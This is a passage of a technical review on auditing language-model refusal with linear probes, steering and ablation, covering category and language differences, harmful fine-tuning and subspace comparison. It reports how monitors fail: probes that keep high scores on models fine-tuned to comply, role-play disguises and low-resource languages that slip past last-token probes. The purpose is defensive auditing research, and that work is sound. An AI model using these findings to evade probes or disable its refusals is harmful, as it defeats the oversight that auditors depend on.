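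Joad and colleagues describe these near-identical results as a single control knob that every direction turns. But at such high strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so differences between directions are hard to see. At a lower strength in Gemma (60 instead of 100), adding a safety or XSTest direction still made the model refuse at least 96% of benign prompts, while adding one of the four directions for unanswerable requests made it refuse only 47% to 71%. The team accepts that the directions' effects differ at moderate strength and become nearly identical only at high strength.

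The wording of the refusals varied more. A language model sorted 25 steered refusals per direction by the reason they gave. In Gemma, the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person always produced refusals about the limits of an AI. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied that it was "not capable of stealing money". The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced refusals that said the request was unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

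In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B with the direction for harmful content on requests for its system prompt, which it already refuses or deflects. Words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" became about four times as frequent, from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was at most 2.16. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the prompts, so the added direction mainly changed the reason it gave.

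The same study tried to disable one kind of refusal at a time by removing sparse-autoencoder features, as Prakash and colleagues did. Removing the 250 features most associated with harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals to disclose the system prompt at 100%. Removing the features associated with questions about the model itself cut those refusals to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

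Separate mechanisms would be expected to produce this selectivity, but the evidence is weak. Each test used at most 20 prompts, and in the second case Gemma mostly switched from open refusals to evasive replies, with little change in what it disclosed. Khindkar and Povarova also report a cosine of 0.25 between trained classifiers for the two kinds of request. But they fitted each classifier to just 20 prompts, and the one for harmful content had a cosine of only 0.68 with the difference in means for the same category. A low cosine between two trained classifiers can therefore result partly from how they were fitted.

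### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to investigate why adding any of the directions has such a similar effect if the directions differ. For each of 11 sets of prompts, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. They report that between 878 and 893 features appear in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The other features on the lists appear in only some of them and respond to, for example, harassment or requests to transcribe audio.

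The reported size of this core can't be right. The paper also gives the overlap between every pair of lists, and at each of the three layers some pair shares only 731 to 787 features. The core contains only features that appear in all 11 lists, so it can't be larger than the overlap between any two of them. A core of that size would still be most of each list. However, only a small fraction of the dictionary is active on any one prompt, so a list of 1,000 may include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. These features would inflate the overlap.

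The feature labels are also unreliable. The labelling procedure, which used GPT-4, described one feature as harmful communications when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media when given only examples from CoCoNot. Still, Joad and colleagues made the models refuse by adding the average direction of just ten highly ranked features, while random features had much weaker effects. They interpret the category directions as different mixtures of largely the same features, with the shared ones producing refusal and the specialised ones influencing its wording.

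### Why the ablation results seem to disagree

Joad and colleagues tested whether ordinary refusals depend on these directions by ablating each one and giving the models more than 200 previously refused requests from all 11 sets. Ablating the WildGuardMix safety direction stopped 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that directions for single categories transfer poorly but share a common core.

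But the text of the same paper says that ablating a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. This claim rests on a separate test with 47 refused requests from each set. After the ablation, Gemma refused none of the requests about hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics, 11% of those from WildGuardMix, and 34% to 45% of the unanswerable requests. The paper describes the ablated direction only as "safety-derived". It is very unlikely to be the WildGuardMix direction from the summary table, which stopped only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals on the safety and XSTest sets in the pooled test. It behaves much more like another direction in the appendix, built from a curated sample of 32 WildGuardMix requests, which stopped 95.7% of the same refusals.

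The appendix also shows that the summary table's "mixed" row combines several recipes. The figures below are the percentages of pooled-test refusals that ablation stopped.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix safety set | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Curated WildGuardMix requests | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Equal mix of all 11 sets, mean of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
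| Mix of short questions with clear refusals, mean of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Mix of short questions with clear refusals, best of five samples | 63.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| "Mixed" row in the summary table | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Qwen's 87.1% comes from the curated WildGuardMix requests and involves no mixing of categories at all. The Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five samples from a mix that the team had filtered for short questions and clear refusals. A plain equal mix did much worse on average, and in Qwen its results ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% depending on the sample. (The Llama column needs an extra caution, because the team tested Llama on requests that a Qwen model had refused. Llama might have answered some of them anyway.)

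Ablating two directions from the same dataset, each based on 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts, stopped 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals, so the choice of prompts within a category evidently matters a great deal. Since the weaker direction fails even on safety requests, its failure elsewhere is no evidence that other requests use a different direction. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by ablating many candidate directions and choosing among them by the effect. Some single-category directions also transfer well. In Qwen, ablating the XSTest direction stopped 73.5% of refusals according to the summary table and 91.8% according to the appendix.

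The directions that worked provide better evidence of a difference between categories. The most effective one in Gemma stopped 96.9% of refusals on the safety and XSTest sets but only 40.6% of refusals of unanswerable requests. The curated direction in Qwen stopped 92.4% and 75.7%, respectively. So in these models, refusals of harmful requests seem to depend largely on something they share, while refusals of unanswerable requests seem to depend partly on something else.

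### Kinds of harm

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) appear at first to reach the opposite conclusion about categories. Activations at the last token of the user's request mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token after it mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. The researchers compute a difference in means at each of these tokens to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction.

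One study computed a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction for each category in CatQA, a dataset of harmful questions sorted by type of risk. In Qwen2 7B, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for the other categories. For the harmfulness directions, the average was 0.6, not far above what using the same harmless prompts for every category could produce by itself. Harmfulness directions also differed by category in Llama 3 8B and, less strongly, in Llama 2 7B.

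Zhao and colleagues found evidence in Qwen2 that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of request. They asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers, and subtracted a harmfulness direction from its activations on prompts from the hate category. Subtracting the hate category's own direction made the model answer "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of the prompts, and the average direction over all categories for 52%. But the direction for adult content also worked every time, so categories with separate labels in the dataset don't necessarily have separate directions in the model. These figures come from whichever layer gave the strongest effect.

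The difference from the results of Joad and colleagues comes mostly from the choice of categories. CatQA contains only harmful questions, whereas the lowest cosines in the 11-set comparison involve requests that are unanswerable but harmless. SorryBench's sets on hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics are the closest match to CatQA, and their directions have an average cosine of 0.86, close to the 0.89 that Zhao and colleagues found in a different model. Token position doesn't explain the difference, because Joad and colleagues also read activations after the user's request, where refusal directions should appear.

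The two studies are therefore compatible. Refusal directions are similar across different kinds of harm and less similar across different reasons to refuse. A probe that reads the end of the request, before the template tokens, is more likely to pick up a direction specific to one kind of harm.

### What a cosine of 0.5 costs a probe

A small model shows how much this matters for a probe. Suppose the auditor trains a probe on category A. Harmless requests score 0 on average, harmful requests in category A score 4, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two random scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so a separation of $d$ gives

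$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $d = 4$, the AUROC is 0.998. The natural threshold is the midpoint, 2, which misses about 2% of category A and flags about 2% of harmless requests.

Suppose a category B is just as far from the harmless requests, but along a direction with cosine $c$ to the probe's. The separation then drops to $4c$, because the probe measures only the component along its own direction.

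| Cosine with the probe's direction | Separation | AUROC | Share of B missed at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.998 | 2% |
| 0.77 | 3.08 | 0.985 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 95% |

At a cosine of 0.5, the probe misses half of category B, even though its AUROC is still 0.92. Lowering the threshold to 1 would cut the misses to 16% but would also flag 16% of harmless requests. A probe along B's own direction would separate B as well as the first probe separates A, so the signal for B is present, but the auditor's probe measures it along the wrong direction.

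Pooling the categories hides the problem. If 90% of the harmful test requests belong to A and 10% to B, the overall AUROC is the weighted average of the two categories' AUROCs, or 0.99 at a cosine of 0.5. An auditor who reports only that number would not notice that the probe picks up only half of the signal for B.

The example assumes equal noise in every direction. In real activations the noise varies, so a cosine alone doesn't determine the AUROC. The auditor has to measure it for each category. (Whether a set of probes, one per category, solves the problem is a separate question.)

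Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure in a detector that compares a request's activations with the average harmful and harmless activations. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected only 21.5% of the sexual content. After the team added a few examples from the same domain, it detected 94.1%. The categories in this test contain only unsafe texts, so the test doesn't measure how many harmless texts the improved detector would flag. Many of the texts also aren't clear requests, so they differ from the detector's original examples in more than the type of harm.

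The Llama 2 version recognised 82.3% of the sexual content even without extra examples, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to that model's harmfulness directions being more similar to one another. But the same version accepted only 35.3% of the safe prompts in another dataset, so it may simply flag more prompts of every kind, including safe ones.

### The same request in another language

A change of language can have the same effect as a change of category, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) wrote a matching harmless version of each of 385 harmful English prompts and translated both sets into 17 other languages. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. Under plain translation, the share of harmful prompts that Llama didn't refuse rose from about 8% in well-resourced languages such as Spanish and German to over 70% in languages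 with less training data, and reached 100% in Yoruba. These figures count every reply that isn't a refusal, so they may include cases where the model didn't understand the prompt.

For each language, Ifebi and colleagues trained probes for harmfulness and measured the angle between the resulting subspace and the English one. The angle was 40° to 65° even in the best-resourced languages, and about 85° to 90° in the least-resourced ones. The cosine is 0.5 at 60° and about 0.09 at 85°, so these cases are close to the last two rows of the table above. Part of the angle may be noise, since two probes trained on different English samples would not align perfectly either.

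They also looked for a cone of up to five directions that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English, then tested each direction in the other languages. Only the main direction carried over to them. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction was 9.7 in English and 5.3 on average in the other languages. Along the other directions, the gap was close to zero or reversed. In the least-resourced languages, even the main direction hardly separated the two groups in any of the models.

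Unlike Wollschläger and colleagues, the *Minionese* team fitted this cone to stored activations and didn't ablate or add its directions, so the result locates a signal but doesn't establish whether refusals depend on it. An earlier study that Ifebi and colleagues build on did intervene, and found that refusal directions taken from English work almost equally well in other languages. This fits the pattern across kinds of harm, which largely share a refusal direction but differ in the harmfulness signal that precedes it.

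An auditor who relies on an English probe could therefore miss most harmful requests in Yoruba or Zulu. Training a new probe for each language improves detection but not refusal. In the second-lowest group, which includes Hindi and Turkish, these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85, but Llama often failed to refuse the prompts they identified as harmful.

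## Can a probe pass a model that has lost its refusals?

A probe that measures along the wrong direction misses some harmful requests. A more serious error in an audit is that the probe scores well while the model still complies with harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause this error, because a linear probe responds to very few of the changes that fine-tuning can make.

### Changes that leave the score alone

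A probe's score is $s(x) = w^\top x + b$. If fine-tuning moves an activation from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the score changes by

$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) = w^\top \delta$$

A change $\delta$ in an activation doesn't affect the probe's score when $\delta$ is at right angles to the probe's weight vector $w$, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* notes of its own probes. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates, so these changes form a subspace of 4,095 dimensions, called the probe's blind subspace. If fine-tuning removes a refusal signal that lies entirely within this subspace, every score at that layer stays the same.

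Changes that are only partly orthogonal can also have little effect on a probe's AUROC. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, rotating the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 30° would lower the old probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993. *Linear Probes Transfer* reports a similar pattern in real models. It compared four base models (models before any chat training) with their successors, and found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. When probes trained on the base models were applied unchanged to the successors, their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

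A probe also can't detect changes to weights after the layer it reads, however many directions it uses, because the activations there depend only on the prompt and the earlier weights. Lee and colleagues created models with such changes when they tested whether freezing layers protects refusal. They froze the first 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and let harmful fine-tuning change only the rest. The model's refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped from at least 92% to at most 1%, but a probe on the frozen layers would give the original and fine-tuned models identical scores on every prompt.

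### Two refusal signals and one probe

The model with a backup from the earlier example refuses if either of two signals, $a$ and $b$, exceeds 1. Here, both signals equal 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and the auditor's probe reads $a$. The table compares the intact model with three altered versions. In the "disconnected" version, the model still computes both signals, but its later layers no longer use them.

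| Version | $a$ and $b$ on harmful requests | Probe's AUROC | Refuses harmful requests? | Refuses with $a$ ablated? | Refuses with $b$ ablated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 and 2 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Disconnected | 2 and 2 | 1 | no | no | no |
| $b$ lost | 2 and 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| $a$ lost | 0 and 2 | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |

The probe gives the same perfect score to the intact model, to a model that never refuses and to a model without a backup. The only version it fails is one that still refuses every harmful request. (Its AUROC there is 0.5 because all the scores are equal, and a tie counts as half.)

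Sending the models a few harmful requests would expose the disconnected version immediately, but only ablating $a$ would expose the loss of $b$.

### Probes on models that comply

Several teams have found something close to the disconnected version in real models. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on 300 harmful examples each. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests from HarmBench. At each layer, the team trained one probe on the original model and another on the fine-tuned one, using last-token activations from 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts. The probes had nearly the same AUROC before and after fine-tuning, and in the late layers it stayed above 0.97 for all three models.

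Because each probe was new, this shows that some linear signal for harmfulness survived, but not that the original one did, as Tian and colleagues point out. Lee and colleagues tested the original signal by using probes they had trained before the fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes had an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997 after fine-tuning, compared with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.958 to 0.973 in the original model. The figures after fine-tuning may be somewhat inflated, because the team tested the old probe on the same prompts they had trained it on.

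Across all six models in that study, the old probes had AUROCs from 0.750 to 0.995 after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. In the main comparison, fine-tuning on this many examples left refusal rates at 6% or less. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts had an AUROC of about 0.84, and the old probes beat it in 67 of 72 tests. A few probes deteriorated noticeably, but most would have given an auditor no reason for concern.

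Keeping the old probe's original threshold gives some warning of lost refusals, but an unreliable one. In 49 of the 72 tests, the probe's accuracy at that threshold was 0.60 or lower, because fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together. In other tests, it was as high as 0.95. Accuracy depended strongly on how far the scores had moved (a rank correlation of −0.80), and scores can move for reasons other than a loss of refusal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that they also shift across the boundary when developers train a model against a fixed probe. An auditor who adjusts the threshold to suit the new scores, as is normal after an update, removes whatever warning the shift gave.

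The ranking probably survives because it doesn't come from refusal training. Lee and colleagues also tested three base models that had never been trained to refuse. On the same prompts, probes on these models had an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. The transfer of probes from base models to chat models, described above, suggests the same. If a probe scores nearly as well before a model has learned to refuse, a good score can't establish that the model still refuses.

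The signal also reflects more than vocabulary. On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts look similar, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer* beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second collection of prompts, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes seem to measure a mixture of harm and the appearance of harm, both of which are distinct from refusal.

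The signal in these models may still have been connected but too weak to cause refusals. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) tested a related possibility by disabling the attention heads that it had linked to refusal and then adding a harm-recognition direction at up to 20 times its normal size. With those later components disabled, strengthening the earlier signal did not restore refusals.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

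Fine-tuning can more easily remove refusal and leave the harmfulness signal in place if the model represents the two separately. Zhao and colleagues concluded that models represent harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal after the template tokens. They based this on exceptional cases in which Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

For each layer and token position, they calculated the average activation on refused harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{rh}}$, and on accepted harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{ah}}$. They then measured which average an activation $h$ was closer to:

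$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{rh}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{ah}})$$

A positive value puts the request with the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the user's request, the average was positive for accepted harmful requests and negative for refused harmless ones. At the last template token after the request, the signs were reversed. (In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in later layers.)

Individual requests varied around these averages. The team's detector, which averages this score over all layers at the last token of the request, flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted, but only 59.3% of those that Llama 3 accepted and 54.6% of those that Qwen2 accepted. Many of the requests that the two newer models wrongly accepted therefore had a weak harmfulness signal. A failure to recognise harm may explain those acceptances just as well as a break between recognition and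 refusal.

The team also removed the template tokens after the request. Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%, Qwen2's from 98% to 81.3% and Llama 2's from 100% to 85.3%. This is consistent with refusal forming on those tokens. But prompts without them are also unlike any in the chat training, and *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) attributes a similar drop in its experiments to that difference.

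The reply-inversion test provides causal evidence. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so ordinary replies can't separate their effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, the same one they used in their comparison of categories. If the added direction makes the model represent the prompt as more harmful, the model should answer "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to refuse, the model should answer "No".

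On harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful prompts, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't reverse the model's judgement. Llama 3 gave similar results with a differently worded question.

The comparison is slightly imperfect because the researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question, but the refusal direction to the whole input. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when applied only to the earlier tokens. Still, a difference in strength alone can't easily explain why the two directions have opposite effects on the answer.

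Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training set. The same layer-averaged score showed little change in the harmfulness signal on those requests, even as the number of training examples rose from 50 to 400. An auditor who measured this signal at the last token of the request would find it nearly intact in a model that had learned to comply.

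More surprisingly, the refusal direction also largely kept its effect after fine-tuning. The team computed the difference in means between harmful requests that the fine-tuned models now accepted and harmless requests that they accepted, this time at the last template token. Adding this direction to other harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, which declined only slightly as the number of training examples grew.

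A change to the two-signal model can reproduce this result. Suppose fine-tuning raises the refusal threshold from 1 to 3 and leaves the signals unchanged. Harmful requests still produce signals of 2, which are now below the threshold, so the model complies with all of them. On a harmless request, adding 2 to $a$ only gives 2, which is too little for a refusal, but adding 4 makes the model refuse. The probe passes this model, and so does activation addition if the auditor adds enough. Ablation can't reveal the problem because there are no refusals left to remove, so the auditor can find it only in the model's ordinary replies.

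### A check from individual features

Yeo and colleagues looked for the same separation in sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they selected the features that contributed most to refusal. They labeled the features selected in all seven categories (7 in Gemma, 10 in Llama) as refusal features and the rest as harm features. The labels therefore depend on how many categories share a feature, not on an independent test of what it represents.

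To test whether the harm features influence the refusal features, the researchers pushed the harm features to negative values and measured the refusal features on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. The refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. As a control, they did the same with random sets of 100 times as many features, which lowered the refusal features by 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would open with "I", as refusals often do, also fell far more than in the control. The harm features evidently help activate the refusal features, which fits the sequence that Zhao and colleagues propose.

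Yeo and colleagues then compared disguised harmful requests that the models had answered with plainly worded versions that they refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker on the disguised versions, but the harm features were only 10% weaker. A probe on Llama's harm features would have changed little between a refused request and an answered one. In Gemma, the drops were 73% and 49%, so the disguise affected both sets, and the separation was much less clean. (Disguises often replace the very words that activate harm features.)

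### Harmful requests that a probe misses

A low probe score can also mislead. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied probes modelled on SafeSwitch, a monitoring system that reads the last token of the prompt and activates a refusal component if the probe's score is high enough. The probes were trained on plainly worded harmful and benign prompts. Doda tested them on new harmful requests, both unchanged and embedded in role play or other misleading framing, and on harmless XSTest prompts.

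The study also tested a diagnostic that uses the whole sequence of activations over the user's text. It first reduces each activation to 64 numbers, then fits two hidden Markov models (statistical models of sequences that switch between a few unobserved states), one to harmful prompts and one to benign ones. For a sequence $z_{1:T}$ of $T$ tokens, it computes

$$s(z_{1:T}) = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\big]$$

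and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold chosen on the plainly worded training prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method flagged.

| Model | Probe, plain harmful | Probe, disguised harmful | Probe, harmless | Sequence diagnostic, disguised harmful | Sequence diagnostic, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
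| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

Of 900 disguised requests per model, the last-token probe missed 250 in Llama, 118 in Mistral and 328 in OLMo. Lowering its threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless prompts, and its false-alarm rate was already high.

Part of the explanation is the blind subspace. Doda's probes first reduce an activation to 64 numbers with a matrix $W$, so they can register changes in at most 64 dimensions. If $\Pi_W$ is the projection onto those dimensions, the share of a direction $d$ that the probe can register is

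$$E_W(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi_W d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

For the direction from benign training prompts to missed requests, this share was only 2.4% to 3.5%. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%. But even the direction from benign to harmful training prompts had a share of only 9.0% to 12.6%, so a low share doesn't by itself mean the probe can't detect a difference. Widening the probe to 1,024 dimensions didn't reliably help. Detection of disguised requests rose to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral and fell to 55.7% in OLMo. Training a wider probe on the same plain prompts still gives it little basis for detecting a difference that those prompts don't contain.

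Doda also applied the last-token probes to earlier tokens. In 279 of the 696 missed prompts, an automatic search found the original harmful request within the disguise. In all 279, the probe's score was above the threshold somewhere in that request and low again at the end of the prompt. In Llama, the average peak score within the request was 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

XSTest's harmless prompts also reached an average peak score of 0.998 in Llama, so a high peak on a disguised request does not show that the probe detected the harm and the signal then faded. Flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high caught every disguised request but also flagged every harmless prompt. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may not mean much.

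The sequence diagnostic is better evidence that the earlier tokens contain usable information. It recovered 236 of the 250 misses on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo, and it raised fewer false alarms than the last-token probe in all three models. But Doda didn't test harmless requests embedded in the same misleading framing, so some of the recovery may come from detecting the framing rather than the harm inside it.

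The study doesn't report which of these requests the models themselves would have refused. In a SafeSwitch system, the refusal component stays off unless the probe activates it, so a miss leaves it off. In an ordinary model, refusal doesn't depend on the auditor's probe, so the model may still refuse a request the probe misses. The result still matters for an audit, because a 95% detection rate on plain requests is weak evidence of how well a probe detects disguised ones.

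### Training the probe on the model's own decisions

Most of the probes above learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts, which may explain why they kept doing so when refusal disappeared. An auditor could instead label each prompt by whether the model refused it. This helps if the refusal labels differ from the harmfulness labels often enough. If the model refuses every harmful training prompt and answers every harmless one, the two sets of labels are identical, so the probe could learn either signal.

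Yeo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training probes on plain prompts and testing them on disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. A probe that tracked the models' decisions would have classified these requests as accepted. The probe on Llama's ordinary activations did so for only 3% of them, and the one on Gemma's did so for 52%. When the researchers restricted the probes to the refusal features, the rates rose to 66% and 85%. Llama's 3% is ambiguous, because a probe that called nearly everything harmful would get the same result on a test containing only harmful requests. But the improvement in both models suggests that choosing features by their effect on refusal matters at least as much as choosing the labels.

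A probe's result also depends on which token it reads. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals from normal replies, and it reached more than 95% accuracy on held-out prompts. They then applied it to every token of the models' reasoning about harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose to a plateau comparable to that of well-aligned models, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

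Probing in the middle of the reasoning would have passed the unsafe models, while probing at the end would have flagged them. The drop in the probe's score at the end also seems to matter for behaviour, because disabling a small share of the attention heads that contributed to it brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. The training labels coincided with harmfulness, since the refusals came from harmful prompts and the normal replies from ordinary conversations. Even so, the probe tracked something closer to the decision to refuse when it read the tokens at the end of the reasoning.

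This suggests probing as late as possible, both in the prompt and in the network. In the two-signal example, a probe on $a$ passes the disconnected model even if it was trained on the intact model's own decisions, because the intact model refused exactly the harmful prompts. The auditor can't train a new probe on the disconnected model either, because it never refuses. Only a probe placed after the break would detect it. But a probe at the end of the network measures much the same thing as the log-odds of the first output token, which the auditor could use instead.

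A reply can begin as a refusal and then turn into harmful content, so correctly predicting the first token isn't enough to predict the whole reply. After another round of harmful fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder 110 harmful requests and grouped the requests by the model's initial probability of refusing. The table shows how many replies in each group began as refusals and then turned harmful.

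| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Refusals that turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 replies, 83 started as refusals but ended up harmful. A probe that perfectly predicted how each reply would open would have passed this model on most of them. The auditor therefore has to label each prompt by the complete reply, and the activations at the end of the prompt may not contain enough information to predict that label.

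Labels from the model's decisions don't reveal the loss of a backup signal either. Suppose the auditor trains a probe on the intact two-signal model, and the probe weights both signals equally. When the model loses $b$, the probe's score on harmful requests drops from 4 to 2, but harmless requests still score 0, so the AUROC is still 1. Retraining the probe on the altered model's decisions doesn't help. The labels are the same, because without an intervention the two models give the same reply to every prompt.

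## Would a probe for several directions be enough?

In the two-signal example, a probe on $a$ gives the same score whether or not the model still has $b$. The obvious remedy is a *subspace probe*, which reads several directions at once. It can be built in several ways, and the choice affects which losses it detects.

### Three designs

An auditor can put $k$ orthonormal directions into the columns of a matrix $V$ and train one classifier $g$ on the $k$ projections:

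$$s(x) = g(V^\top x)$$

If $g$ is linear with weights $u$, the score is $u^\top V^\top x = (Vu)^\top x$, which is an ordinary linear probe with weight vector $Vu$. Its blind subspace is therefore as large as any single probe's, whatever $k$ is. So $g$ has to be non-linear. One example is the RFM classifier that Winninger used, which compares activations using a distance that gives more weight to informative directions.

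The auditor can instead train a battery of separate probes, one for each category of request. A monitor built this way flags a prompt if any probe's score $s_j$ exceeds its threshold $t_j$:

$$\max_j \big(s_j(x) - t_j\big) > 0$$

This rule suits monitoring better than auditing. If the two-signal model loses $b$, the probe on $a$ still flags every harmful prompt, so the battery as a whole seems to work perfectly. An auditor should therefore evaluate each probe separately and raise an alarm if any of them fails.

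In a subspace comparison, the auditor estimates the refusal subspaces of the audited model and a reference model, then measures the angles between them, without scoring any prompts.

### Comparing subspaces by principal angles

Two lines have one angle between them, but two $k$-dimensional subspaces have $k$ *principal angles*. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to Björck and Golub (1973). If the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of $V_A^\top V_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles:

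$$V_A^\top V_B = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \dots, \cos\theta_k)\,Q^\top$$

The first angle is the smallest between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions orthogonal to those already paired. An angle near 0° means the subspaces nearly share a direction, and an angle near 90° means one contains a direction nearly orthogonal to the other.

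Suppose $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ span the reference model's subspace, and $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,\,0.5,\,0.87)$ span the audited model's. The matrix of dot products has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. The models share one direction, and the other has turned by 60°.

Comparing the basis vectors pair by pair would be misleading. The vectors $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ and $(0.71, -0.71, 0)$ make angles of 45° or 135° with the reference vectors, but the two pairs span the same plane, so both principal angles are 0°.

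Two subspaces can get a perfect similarity score even when the audited model has lost a direction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) compares subspaces of different dimensions by averaging the cosines of their principal angles, and notes that the average is 1 when the larger subspace contains the smaller one. If the audited model keeps $(1,0,0)$ and loses its other direction, the only angle left to measure is 0°, so the average is 1. The auditor therefore has to compare the dimensions as well as the angles.

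The usual random baseline is also too low. For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is $k/d$. With $k = 16$ and $d = 4{,}096$, a typical cosine is about 0.06, so even badly damaged refusal directions could overlap with the reference model's subspace more than chance would predict. A better baseline is the overlap between two estimates of the reference model's subspace, each made from a different sample of prompts.

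The choice of $k$ also affects the angles. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in toxic and safe text. For the same data, the median principal angle was about 58° with two directions and 37° with fifty. An auditor who sets a limit of, say, 45° has to fix $k$ beforehand, or the choice of $k$ could determine whether the model passes.

Large angles don't necessarily mean damage. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned bilingual models that used largely the same neurons. Their main directions still diverged substantially in the upper layers. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* also measured strong drift of refusal directions in the deeper layers during ordinary fine-tuning.

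### How many directions to look for

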